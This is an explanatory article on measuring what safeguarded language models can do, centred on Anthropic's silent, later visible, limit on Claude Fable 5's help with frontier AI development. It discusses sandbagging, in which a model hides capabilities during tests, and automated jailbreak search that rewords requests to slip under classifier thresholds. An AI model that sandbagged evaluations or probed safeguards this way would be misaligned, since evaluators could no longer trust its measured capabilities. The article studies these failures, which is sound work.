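# Restricted help with AI development, and how to measure what a filtered model can do

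## What is the difference between what a model can do and what it is seen to do?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text, including computer code. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sell access to the most capable models but limit what the public versions will do, most often in subjects such as biological weapons and hacking. In June 2026, with a model called Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also began restricting help with building frontier AI systems, the most advanced models of the day.

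Limits like these make it harder to measure what a model can do, at a time when a good deal depends on measuring it correctly. If someone gives the public product a hard task and gets a poor answer, they cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model lacks the skill or something kept it from showing that skill.

### The model and the system around it

Training produces weights, which are billions of numbers used to calculate how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. A deployed system adds software that splits the user's words into units the model can process and picks a continuation from the calculated probabilities. The developer usually also places hidden instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text. Many systems give the model tools, such as a web browser or a computer for running its code. The developer can also add safeguards, meaning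 anything that limits what the model will do for users. A common safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category.

Two products can therefore use the same weights and behave differently. Fable 5 and the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 are an example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report of test results that accompanied their release, describes them as two configurations of one model.

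A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The evaluator picks a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model and a rule for scoring the results. The tasks may be exam questions with an answer key, or projects that would take a skilled person days.

Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for the automation of AI research. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably have to do with such automation. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that the chemical and biological risk from Claude Opus 5 did not exceed that from Mythos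 5, so it applied the same protections as for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, which let it apply its judgement on automated research for the stronger model to Opus 4.8 as well.

The right measurement depends on the decision. A firm choosing a coding assistant needs to know how the product behaves with its filters on. A developer assessing what would happen if someone stole the weights or bypassed the classifiers needs to know what the model can do without restrictions.

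### Two quantities and the gap between them

Both measurements are easier to keep apart with some notation. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance, and an elicitation method includes everything the evaluator does to that end: the wording of the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, perhaps some further training. Let S(w, e, t) be the average score that weights w get on task t under method e. Let E be the set of methods that the evaluators allow themselves, and B their budget in money, computing time and staff hours. Underlying capability is then the best score within those limits:

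> C(w, t) = max S(w, e, t), where e runs over the methods in E that cost at most B

Observed performance is the score of one particular system d (the weights plus whatever surrounds them) under the one method e₀ that the tester happened to use:

> P(d, e₀, t) = S(d, e₀, t)

The gap is the difference:

> G = C(w, t) − P(d, e₀, t)

Take an imaginary set of 100 programming tasks. Evaluators with a free hand and a decent budget get the model to solve 80. With a plain prompt and no filters it solves 60. The public product, with the same plain prompt, solves 45. Then C is 0.80, P is 0.45 and the gap is 35 percentage points. Adding and subtracting the middle figure splits the gap in two:

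> G = (C(w, t) − S(w, e₀, t)) + (S(w, e₀, t) − S(d, e₀, t))

In the example, that is 20 points plus 15. The 15 points come from the software around the weights. The 20 points come from everything else, including any tendency to refuse in the weights themselves, so they should not all be attributed to a tester's lack of effort.

The definition is incomplete until E and B are specified. Suppose a model solves a task in one out of ten independent attempts. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.1)ᵏ, which is 10% for one attempt and about 96% for thirty. Whether the model "can" do the task depends on whether thirty attempts fit the budget and whether the user has an easy way to identify the one that worked. Given unlimited attempts, even a program that outputs random letters will eventually write a correct proof of any provable theorem, but nobody would say it can do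 mathematics.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a study of how training changes reasoning in language models, handles this by setting cut-offs on the probability that a model answers a task correctly within a limit on computation. Tasks are out of reach if that probability is practically zero, and count as a capability if it exceeds a floor chosen to exclude lucky guesses. Results on the tasks in between vary a lot from one attempt to the next. An evaluator can build the same idea into C by counting a task as solved only when the success rate exceeds the floor.

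Further training is the most difficult member of E to interpret, because with enough of it evaluators could teach the model a new skill and then report that they had discovered it. Evaluators usually address this by looking at how much computing power the further training took. If a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training is enough to bring out a skill, the model probably had it already. If it takes a great deal, the evaluators have arguably built a different model. There is no sharp line between these cases, which is a good reason to report the computing power used for further training along with the score.

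### Where the gap comes from

Six causes account for most of the difference between C and P, and they sit in different places.

| Cause | Where it sits | Who originates it | What the tester gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | The test: prompt, tools, time, number of attempts | The tester | Poor or unfinished work |
| Trained refusal | The weights | The developer | A reply in which the model declines |
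| Classifier block | A separate program that reads requests or answers | The developer | An error or a notice instead of an answer |
| Fallback | Routing software that hands a flagged request to a less capable model | The developer | The other model's answer |
| Silent degradation | Anywhere between request and answer | The developer | A weakened answer, with no notice |
| Sandbagging | The weights | The model | A deliberately poor answer |

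The developer chose to impose four of these, so it can in principle remove them and measure what changes. How hard that is depends on where each one sits. An engineer can quickly switch off a classifier, a fallback rule or most other software outside the weights. A safeguards-off test, which disables the external filters, removes the 15-point part of the gap in the example above. It doesn't remove refusals, because those come from the weights. To remove them, the developer needs a helpful-only model, a version without the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, which requires more training or a copy from an earlier stage. A safeguards-off test of a model that still refuses can therefore give a result well below C.

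*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines sandbagging as deliberate underperformance and separates two settings. A model may hide a dangerous capability in a test to avoid restrictions on its deployment, or it may hold back effort on safety-critical work, such as security review or monitoring other AI systems. In both settings, the model itself creates the gap between what it can do and what it is seen to do, so there is no outside filter to switch off.

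The experiments behind the term are less clear-cut than its definition. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, points out that in the paper that coined the term, a system prompt told the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might give away dangerous information. Such an experiment shows that a model can underperform when instructed to, but not that it would do so on its own.

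The division between developer and model is also not always clear. All of a model's habits, including sandbagging, come from training in some way, and training a model to refuse questions about weapons can make it refuse harmless questions about viruses that nobody meant to restrict. The table sorts limits by whether a person decided on them. This matters for measurement because a person who decided on a limit can usually report it.

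The last column is the main difficulty for an outside tester. A refusal or an error message shows that something intervened, but weak elicitation, silent degradation, sandbagging and inability all produce the same result, a mediocre answer.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

Cognitive scientists have worked with a similar problem since 1965, when the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge or capacity a person has, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. Performance can overstate or understate competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who cheats and passes without knowing the material, and a student who knows it and fails from nerves. Psychologists guard against both errors. According to the paper, researchers who study language models guard almost exclusively against overestimating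 competence, and seldom check whether a bad score reflects a real lack of it.

Low scores also deserve suspicion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model not trained for conversation may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, yet still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. It also notes that human subjects often get instructions and practice trials before a test, while models get neither.

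Because C is a maximum, every score that anyone obtains with an allowed method, within the budget, is a lower bound on it. One success is therefore enough to show that the model can do something, while a failure rules out only the method that was tried. The evaluators cannot try every method in E, since the number of possible prompts alone is practically endless. To conclude that the model is unable to do something, they must also assume that they searched so well that no better method remains.

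Successful results can also be misleading if they come from luck, from answers the model memorised in training, or from a loophole in the scoring. An evaluator can check for these with fresh questions and repeated runs, but those checks don't rule out the existence of a better prompt.

This is a problem for safety decisions, because the developer wants an upper bound on what the model can do. The usual argument is that the evaluators tried as hard as any user will. On its own, this argument is weak, because a test team has a few weeks before release, while the public then has months and vastly more people. The argument is stronger if the evaluators have something the public will lack, such as a helpful-only model, permission to train the model further, or far more computing power per task.

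Anthropic used to rely on a suite of automated AI research tasks that it called rule-out evaluations. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that the model lacked the abilities needed to meaningfully speed up AI research. This reasoning holds only if the model failed because it lacked those abilities. The suite has since stopped working for a different reason. Mythos 5 passed the thresholds on all but one of the tasks, and Anthropic no longer bases its risk judgement on the suite.

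METR, an organisation that tests AI models independently of their developers, had the same problem. It tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but reported that it could not. The model had solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. Finding an upper bound therefore requires both strong elicitation and tasks hard enough for a well-elicited model to fail.

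### A gap with no filter in it

One task in Anthropic's suite shows how large the gap can get when the model is unrestricted. The model must speed up the training program of a small language model. Each trial's score is the original training time divided by the fastest time the model achieves with code that passes every correctness test, so a score of 30× means an hour of training now takes two minutes. Anthropic treats any score above 4× as worth four to eight hours of human effort.

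In June 2026 the company reran the task on its recent models, averaging the results of roughly 30 independent trials for each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 50.67×. Opus 4.8 reached 32.64×, more than a third less and hardly better than the 30.75× of the older Opus 4.6. The drop was odd because Anthropic had launched Opus 4.8 as an improvement on Opus 4.7 across benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models.

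The likely explanation, based on the trial records, is that Opus 4.8 typically did one round of follow-up optimisation, judged the result sufficient and stopped. Its strongest attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7, so Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 seemed to have the capability but did not use it as consistently. Anthropic's explanation does not involve refusals or a classifier.

The 32.64× figure is a value of P, as defined above, for a method in which the model decides when the work is finished. Somebody who wanted fast training code would not settle for that average, but would run the model thirty times and keep the fastest program, which takes little judgement because the programs can simply be timed. The two models come out much closer by that method, though it is hard to say how much closer because Anthropic's table lists only averages. One could test the explanation by sending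 the model back for a second and third round whenever it stops. If its score then rose to the level of Opus 4.7, weak elicitation would account for the whole difference.

Relying on these averages could lead to a wrong decision. The actual threshold was 4×, and both models were far above it. But if the threshold had been 40×, the averages would have put Opus 4.7 on the dangerous side and its successor on the safe side, even though their abilities were very similar.

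The comparison also depended on a correction to the test. Anthropic had not specified which processor to use in earlier runs, so scores varied with the hardware. The published score for Opus 4.7 from that period was 34.77×. On standardized hardware, the same weights scored 50.67×, nearly 50% higher. Comparing the new score for Opus 4.8 with the old score for Opus 4.7 would have shown a near tie and hidden the puzzle.

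### What it means for a model to have a capability

So far, "can" has meant whatever the best allowed method gets a model to do. Philosophers have long disputed what abilities are, mostly with people in mind, and parts of that dispute also apply to models.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses a trained tennis player to distinguish general from specific ability. She has the specific ability to serve when she is at the service line with a racquet and a ball. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she lacks that specific ability but keeps the general ability her training gave her. Similarly, if a classifier blocked every answer of a certain kind, the system as a whole could not give such an answer, but the model's weights would still have the general ability to produce it.

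The best-known theory of ability is the conditional analysis. In its simplest form, it holds that a person is able to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. The theory looks promising for language models because a model that refuses a task hasn't tried it, so its failure doesn't show that it is unable. But a language model may not try to do anything in the sense that people do.

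The philosophers Harding and Sharadin have adapted the theory to avoid this problem. On their version, a model counts as trying to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task, and they propose a behavioural test for this. Suppose a model is asked to add 17 and 25 and answers 42. If it was trying to add, changing 17 to 18 should change its answer, but rewording the question should not. If the prompt had told the model to reply 42 to any question, changing the numbers would not change the output, and the correct answer would be no evidence that the model can add. On this account, a model has a capability if there are some conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. The evaluator varies the conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and scores the rest.

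This account explains trained refusal well. Such training mostly changes how often the model tries, not how well it does when it tries, so the capability remains but is harder to draw out. The account is less helpful for Opus 4.8, which clearly did try but gave up early. In that case, the explanation depends on the clause about conditions, just as it depended on the choice of method in C.

Sandbagging is a harder case. A model could work out every sum correctly and then add one before it answers. Its answers would change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording changes, so it would pass the behavioural test for trying, and the evaluator would record a failed attempt at addition. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone may not show what an output is directed at, and that researchers may have to look inside the model. That looks unavoidable for a model that sandbags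 consistently, unless some other method gets it to answer honestly.

An older objection is that a model may be unable to do a task even if it would succeed if it tried. Suppose that, after training against some harmful task, no prompt could get the model to attempt it. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say that it can no longer do the task, because it cannot try. The same objection arises for people, since someone may be capable of an act in every respect except that she cannot bring herself to attempt it.

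*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) offers a repair, on which John can swim across the river if some action is practically available to him such that, if he tries to do it, he swims across. Harding and Sharadin think they could adopt this amendment and measure how available an action is by the probability that the model produces a given kind of output. A model perfectly trained to refuse a task would then lack the capability to do it, because no output it was at all likely to produce would lead to the task being done.

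Philosophers still argue over whether the repair succeeds. An evaluator can leave that question open and ask how much effort it would take to recover the behaviour. If no prompt recovers it but a few hours of further training would, C is close to zero for a user who can only send prompts and high for someone who has stolen the weights.

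## What did Anthropic do to Claude Fable 5's help with AI development?

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners that defend critical software, and Claude Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, to everyone else. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that new classifiers would watch for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs). If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, would answer it, and the user would see a notice.

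The announcement left out a fourth subject, which Anthropic disclosed only in section 1.5 of the system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the release, quotes that section in full. Anthropic had added safeguards against "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model). Its examples were pretraining pipelines (the software for the first and largest stage of training), distributed training infrastructure (which spreads a training run over many chips) and chip design. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively, and users would not be notified.

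Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Both figures cover all customers, most of whom never train a model. Suppose all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations. If they sent 0.1% of all requests, the limit would have affected 30% of their requests. If they were heavy users and sent 1% of all requests, it would have affected 3%. The chance of a weakened answer for someone who builds language models for a living could therefore have been a hundred or even a thousand times the overall 0.03%.

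### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic listed prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It introduced them with "such as", so it is unclear from the list which of them the released product used.

Prompt modification is the simplest method. Software changes the text before it reaches the model, for example by adding an instruction to give only general advice. The model's weights stay the same. One drawback is that a persistent user may get the model to repeat the added instruction.

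A steering vector acts on the calculation inside the model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which carry what the model has worked out so far. Researchers can run the model on two sets of texts, one that shows some behaviour and one that doesn't, and subtract the average activations of the second set from those of the first. The result is a vector v. During a later request, the software adds a multiple of v to the activations h:

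> h′ = h + αv

This pushes the model towards the behaviour, and α sets how strongly. If the behaviour is expert engineering, a negative α should make the engineering worse. If α is too large, the output tends to become incoherent, so α needs tuning.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. One common kind leaves a large table of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin tables:

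> W′ = W + BA

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. If B is 10,000 by 8 and A is 8 by 10,000, together they hold 160,000, or 0.16% as many. A developer could train such an add-on to give weaker answers on one subject and load it only when a classifier flags a request. For those requests, Fable 5 would no longer run on exactly the same weights as Mythos 5.

None of these methods has to put errors into the answer. Anthropic wrote that Claude would still respond helpfully and that it expected little change in behaviour beyond the reduced effectiveness. That description is closer to vague advice about a training pipeline than to code with a planted bug, which would harm the user much more. But a user who can't see the intervention can't check which one they got.

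Some evidence about the first version comes from section 7.6 of the revised card, which covers model welfare, or whether a model has interests that matter morally. Anthropic reported there that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in running copies of Mythos 5, and behaviour that looked like distress. The company then tracked outward signs of distress and the model's internal activity. By these measures, the model showed no more distress with the launched version than without restrictions. Anthropic also gave the model internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and the company considered the central ones resolved by launch. The model later preferred the visible replacement, though it still had some objections.

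The interviews are weak evidence about anything the model might feel, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as unusually sceptical of its own self-reports. The reasoning failures are more informative. They suggest that a crude attempt to weaken one skill can disrupt the model's reasoning more generally, and that the developers had to refine the method until the disruption no longer showed. That refinement would also remove clues an outsider might have noticed.

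### The reversal

The passage was on page 13 of a 319-page document, and readers found it within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, collected reactions from open-source researchers and from safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, found it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety had been hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

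Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, suggested that Fable would turn "a bit dumb" on the AI part of Alzheimer's research. The stated target was narrower, the building of frontier language models, but the complaint was hard to rebut because nobody outside the company could check where the limit applied. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics also feared the secrecy would keep academic researchers from benchmarking the model.

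Anthropic backed down late on 10 June. A spokesperson told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right." In a thread on X that night, Anthropic announced that from that week on, flagged requests about AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about hacking and biology already did.

In the revised system card, published on 11 June, Anthropic describes a classifier for frontier LLM development that works like the other new classifiers. In the company's apps, Opus 4.8 answers flagged requests, and the user sees which model answered. In the API, the interface for other software, Anthropic blocks flagged requests and gives a reason, unless the programmer has opted in to automatic fallback. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the classifiers apply only to Fable 5, not to Mythos 5. The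 new section 1.5 no longer contains the 0.03% estimate or a remark that Anthropic introduced the safeguards in light of recent models' ability to speed up their own development.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop the whole category. He objects to restricting the work at all, and making the limit visible did not address that.

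### Why restrict this work?

To explain the restriction, Anthropic cited section 6.1 of its February 2026 Risk Report, which describes the danger of accelerating other AI developers. Those developers might build systems as risky as Anthropic's own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The company said it remained uncertain how severe this risk was. It added that its terms of service already forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and that with a technical barrier it avoids helping the people most willing to ignore those terms.

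This argument works only if the model's help makes a real difference to a developer. In the same card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research staff, especially the senior ones, and that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. These judgments are compatible with the argument, since a model could save a rival months of work without doubling anyone's speed. But the case for the restriction then depends on a moderate speed-up that Anthropic did not quantify.

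Critics suspected a commercial motive. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert asked why AI research had no visible classifier when the other restricted subjects did, and argued that the unequal treatment looked far more like protection of the company's competitive position. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was letting itself use its best model for frontier AI research while limiting everyone else. He thought this would advance the frontier anyway and also concentrate power.

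Anthropic's wording gives some support to the commercial reading. The heading of section 7.6 contains the phrase "competitive use safeguards", and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, defines the restricted category as help with developing competing AI models. The danger Anthropic describes comes from developers with poor safeguards, but the restriction applies to competitors however careful they are. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes verification programmes that give security professionals and life-science organisations more access, but no equivalent for AI developers that can show they have good safeguards.

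This may have innocent explanations. Judging another laboratory's safety practices is probably harder than confirming that an organisation does legitimate drug research. And a company that only wanted to protect its market could have gone much further. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes a non-compete clause broad enough to cover training almost any machine learning model, while the classifier targets a narrow set of tasks and still leaves the user with a strong model. Either motive could lead to nearly the same policy, so we can't tell from the policy alone which one drove it. Anthropic's response to an exemption request from a rival with comparable safeguards would be stronger evidence.

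### The argument over silence

The security argument for a silent limit is that it gives attackers less feedback. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, and attackers can search for one automatically by sending prompts, seeing whether a classifier blocks them, and rewording the ones that get furthest. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* cites the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, which used this kind of search to find jailbreaks that worked generally against Anthropic's classifiers. When a block is visible, the attacker knows at once that an attempt failed. With a silent limit, the attacker gets an answer that may be weakened or may just be mediocre, and has to evaluate the work to find out.

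Anthropic's own explanation put more weight on speed. In its thread, the company said that visible safeguards take time because they have to withstand people probing them. It said it could aim invisible safeguards more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

People disagree about how much protection silently weakening the answers would have given. One reader of the essay commented that a serious adversary would study the pattern for a few hours and then treat weakened answers as refusals, so only ordinary users would be fooled. Another doubted this, because an attacker who has never seen the unrestricted model's work on AI research has nothing to compare the answers with. The second reader seems right about an attacker's position early on, but each undegraded answer that slips through and each new rival model gives the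 attacker more to compare with. Anthropic had also disclosed that the limit existed, so competitors knew to look for it.

The essay's most practical argument against silent filtering is that users can't report a mistake they can't see. The biology filter, by contrast, is visible. On 10 June a writer for Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system downgraded him to Opus 4.8. A day later the same question got a normal answer. If the filter had been silent, he would have read a perhaps slightly worse definition and seen no mistake to report.

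A researcher who commented on the essay after the reversal had been using Fable 5 to check doubtful mathematics in a machine learning preprint when the system switched to Opus 4.8. The researcher wrote that Opus 4.8 did the work well enough that they would not have noticed the switch without the notification. This suggests that the restriction hindered that user little, but also that users are poor judges of whether a restriction has been applied.

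The same lack of feedback would let a developer widen the restricted category without outsiders being able to tell. Users might notice a general decline and blame an ordinary fault in the model. There's no evidence that Anthropic widened the category in the day and a half before it reversed course, but the worry is what a company could do with a silent limit over several years.

The safeguard also makes Fable 5 harder to trust for researchers whose work is close to what it restricts. Much technical safety research, such as work on how models represent information internally or on training them to behave safely, involves the same activities as frontier development. The essay's author spoke to many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were very reluctant to use Fable 5. Even a small risk per answer adds up over a project. If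 each answer had a 3% chance of being weakened, as in the heavy-user example above, and answers were affected independently, which is unrealistic, the chance that at least one of 50 answers was weakened would be 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. The researcher would have no way of knowing which one.

A silent limit also resembles a failure that safety researchers are trying to detect. In the card, Anthropic assesses the risk that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developer did not intend, might undermine research at other AI companies. An outsider who caught Fable 5 giving worse help than it could with a training pipeline could not have known whether the developer or the model was responsible.

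If silent restrictions are harder to get around, it is odd that Anthropic did not use them for hacking and biology, where the dangers seem more immediate. The essay raises this puzzle but does not solve it. Anthropic's explanation about speed suggests a partial answer. The company had already deployed classifiers for harmful chemistry and biology with all its recent frontier models, but it may not have had one for AI development that was ready to withstand probing.

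The type of harm may also have mattered. A single good answer about a weapon could be catastrophic, so a filter has to block it completely. Help with AI development causes harm gradually, over many answers, so making those answers worse on average reduces the harm. Weakening answers without telling the user would also be dangerous in security work, because a defender whose model failed to find the holes in a program would conclude that the program was safe.

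Scale is another possible reason. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, so up to 5% did. Secretly weakening answers in that many sessions would have made it hard to trust the product for anything. All three explanations are guesses, since Anthropic didn't discuss the comparison in its thread.

The case against silence seems stronger. Silence would have improved security less as attackers learned what to look for, but it reduced trust among all honest users near the boundary and would have kept doing so for as long as the policy lasted.

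### The price of a visible limit

Anthropic warned in the same thread that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives while the company improved the classifiers. A classifier gives each request a score and flags those above a threshold. If attackers can see whether a request was flagged, they will reword a forbidden request until it scores just below the threshold. The developer can respond by lowering the threshold, but this also flags more harmless requests that look similar.

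When a classifier looks for something as rare as attempts at frontier LLM development, even a small error rate produces many mistakes. Suppose 200 of a million requests are such attempts. A silent classifier with a high threshold catches 150 of them and wrongly flags 150 other requests, so it flags 0.03% of traffic. Half of its flags are mistakes, but nobody would know because it is silent. A visible classifier with a lower threshold catches 195 but also flags one harmless request in a thousand, or about 1,000 requests, so roughly 84% of its flags are mistakes. These numbers are invented, apart from the 0.03%.

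By September, Anthropic was more confident and listed the category among those with low volumes of false positives, though its guide for programmers still warns that harmless machine learning work can trigger it. But a filter that rarely acts could produce few false positives even if it were wrong most of the times it acted.

Anthropic also charges for requests blocked under this category, even when the model has produced no output, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. This restores a little of the protection that silence was supposed to provide, because every probe now costs money. At $10 per million tokens (short units of text) sent to Fable 5, an attacker could send 100,000 probes of 1,000 tokens each for $1,000. A large laboratory would hardly notice that cost, though it may put off an individual.

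### Later models

Anthropic kept the restriction and has extended it to some later models but not others.

| Model | Limit on frontier LLM development | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, at launch | Yes, silent | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer |
| Fable 5, after the reversal | Yes, visible | Opus 4.8 answers, or the API returns a refusal |
| Opus 5 | No | – |
| Fable 5.1 | Yes, visible | An Opus model answers, or the API returns a refusal |
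| Opus 5.5 | Yes, visible | Opus 5 answers, or the API returns a refusal |

Anthropic says that it matches safeguards to a model's capabilities, and the pattern mostly fits. Anthropic judged Opus 5, released in July, to be no more capable overall than Fable 5 and left this kind of work unrestricted on it. Opus 5.5 improves on Opus 5 and has classifiers similar to those on the Fable models. Developers who can't get help from Fable 5 can still take the same request to Opus 5, so the restriction withholds only what Fable 5 can do beyond Opus 5. The size of that difference on the restricted tasks has to be measured.

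The published examples have also changed. The original card named pretraining pipelines first. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, instead lists distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and kernel development for certain non-standard chips. A kernel is a small program that runs directly on a chip and does much of the heavy arithmetic in training. Both lists only give examples, so the change doesn't show that pretraining pipelines are now allowed.

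The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A researcher can trigger a fallback by having the model read a paper that the classifiers flag, and the conversation then stays with the Opus model until the researcher switches back.

Two smaller models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also have safety classifiers, but Anthropic does not specify in its guide for programmers whether these classifiers cover frontier LLM development. It does explain there how to find out which model answered a request and, if a classifier blocked the request, usually which category was responsible. During Fable 5's first days, a tester could not find out either of these things for work on AI development.

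## How does a filter change a test score?

A classifier divides a test's tasks into those it flags and those it doesn't. The model handles unflagged tasks as it would without a filter. The result on flagged tasks depends on what the developer's system does next and how the tester counts it. Now that Fable 5's limits are visible, a tester can find out which tasks were flagged and then infer a good deal about the unfiltered model.

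Let q be the trigger rate, here the share of test tasks on which the classifier acts. Let u be the success rate on the untouched tasks and r the success rate that the tester records for the flagged ones. The score of the filtered system is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group:

> P = (1 − q)u + qr

Only r depends on how the system and the tester treat flagged tasks. If a block counts as a failure, r is zero. If a fallback model answers instead, r is that model's success rate on the flagged tasks, f. Without the filter, r would be the original model's success rate on those tasks, m. The filter therefore lowers the score by qm when blocks count as failures, and by q(m − f) when a fallback model answers.

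In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, the classifier leaves 70 unflagged, and the model solves 49 of them. The classifier flags the other 30, of which the fallback model solves 9 and the unfiltered model would solve 18.

| What happens to the 30 flagged tasks | Solved | Counted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks count as failures | 49 | 100 | 49% |
| The fallback model answers | 49 + 9 | 100 | 58% |
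| The unfiltered model answers | 49 + 18 | 100 | 67% |
| The tester drops them | 49 | 70 | 70% |

The same weights can thus score from 49% to 70% on the same test. An outside tester can produce every figure in the table except the 67%, the model's score without its filter. Even 67% may understate the model's underlying capability, since better prompts or more attempts could raise the score.

### How much an outsider can infer

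The outsider knows that the model solved 49 tasks and that the classifier flagged 30. If the unfiltered model would have solved none of those 30, its score is 49%. If it would have solved them all, its score is 79%. With no other information about the flagged tasks, the score S of the unfiltered model lies between these limits:

> (1 − q)u ≤ S ≤ (1 − q)u + q

The interval is always as wide as the trigger rate. Running the test again doesn't narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from answers that nobody has seen.

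The range narrows if we assume that the unfiltered model would solve at least as many of the flagged tasks as the fallback model does, which raises the lower limit to 58%. This is probably true, because developers normally choose a fallback model that is weaker than the one it replaces. The assumption could fail on a particular test (Opus 4.8 did worse than the older Opus 4.7 at speeding up training code), but it seems fairly safe across a varied set of tasks.

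Readers of a published result often know less than the tester. If the tester reports only the 58% score and the trigger rate, readers can't tell how many of the 58 solved tasks the fallback model solved. It could be any number from 0 to 30, so the unfiltered score could be anywhere from 28% to 88%, an interval twice as wide as before. The tester could halve that interval, without running more tests, by also reporting the score with blocks counted as failures.

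Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, publishes enough data to do this calculation. Its *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives results for a run in which Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 served as fallback models. On SRE Bench, a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% (60 tasks), or 10.69% (28 tasks) if assisted tasks count as failures. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), while 32 of the 195 assisted tasks succeeded (16%).

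The unfiltered model's score on that test could be anywhere from 10.7% to 85.1%. That range is nearly useless as a measurement, even though the leaderboard score of 22.90% looks precise. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks, a fallback model helped with only 23 of 267 tasks, so the range is narrower, from 79.0% to 87.6%.

### Why dropping flagged tasks misleads

Dropping the flagged tasks looks like the fairest procedure, since it scores only work that the model did itself. It gives the right answer if the model would do equally well on both groups. Otherwise the error is:

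> u − S = q(u − m)

In the invented example, the unfiltered model solves 70% of the untouched tasks and 60% of the flagged ones, so dropping the flagged tasks overstates its score by 0.3 × 10, or 3 points. If it could solve only 6 of the 30 flagged tasks, dropping them would overstate its score by 15 points. If the flagged tasks were easier than the rest, dropping them would understate its score.

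Classifiers block tasks by subject, so there is little reason to expect the answered and refused tasks to be equally hard. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* describes 10,552 runs on biology benchmarks. Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks on pathogens and often refused to interpret human genomes. It never refused tasks on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and seldom refused to write routine data-processing code. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, it answered 7 of 100 tasks. A score on those seven would be a score on a different and much smaller test. LatchBio concluded that the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 was quite difficult to quantify, and described individual tasks instead.

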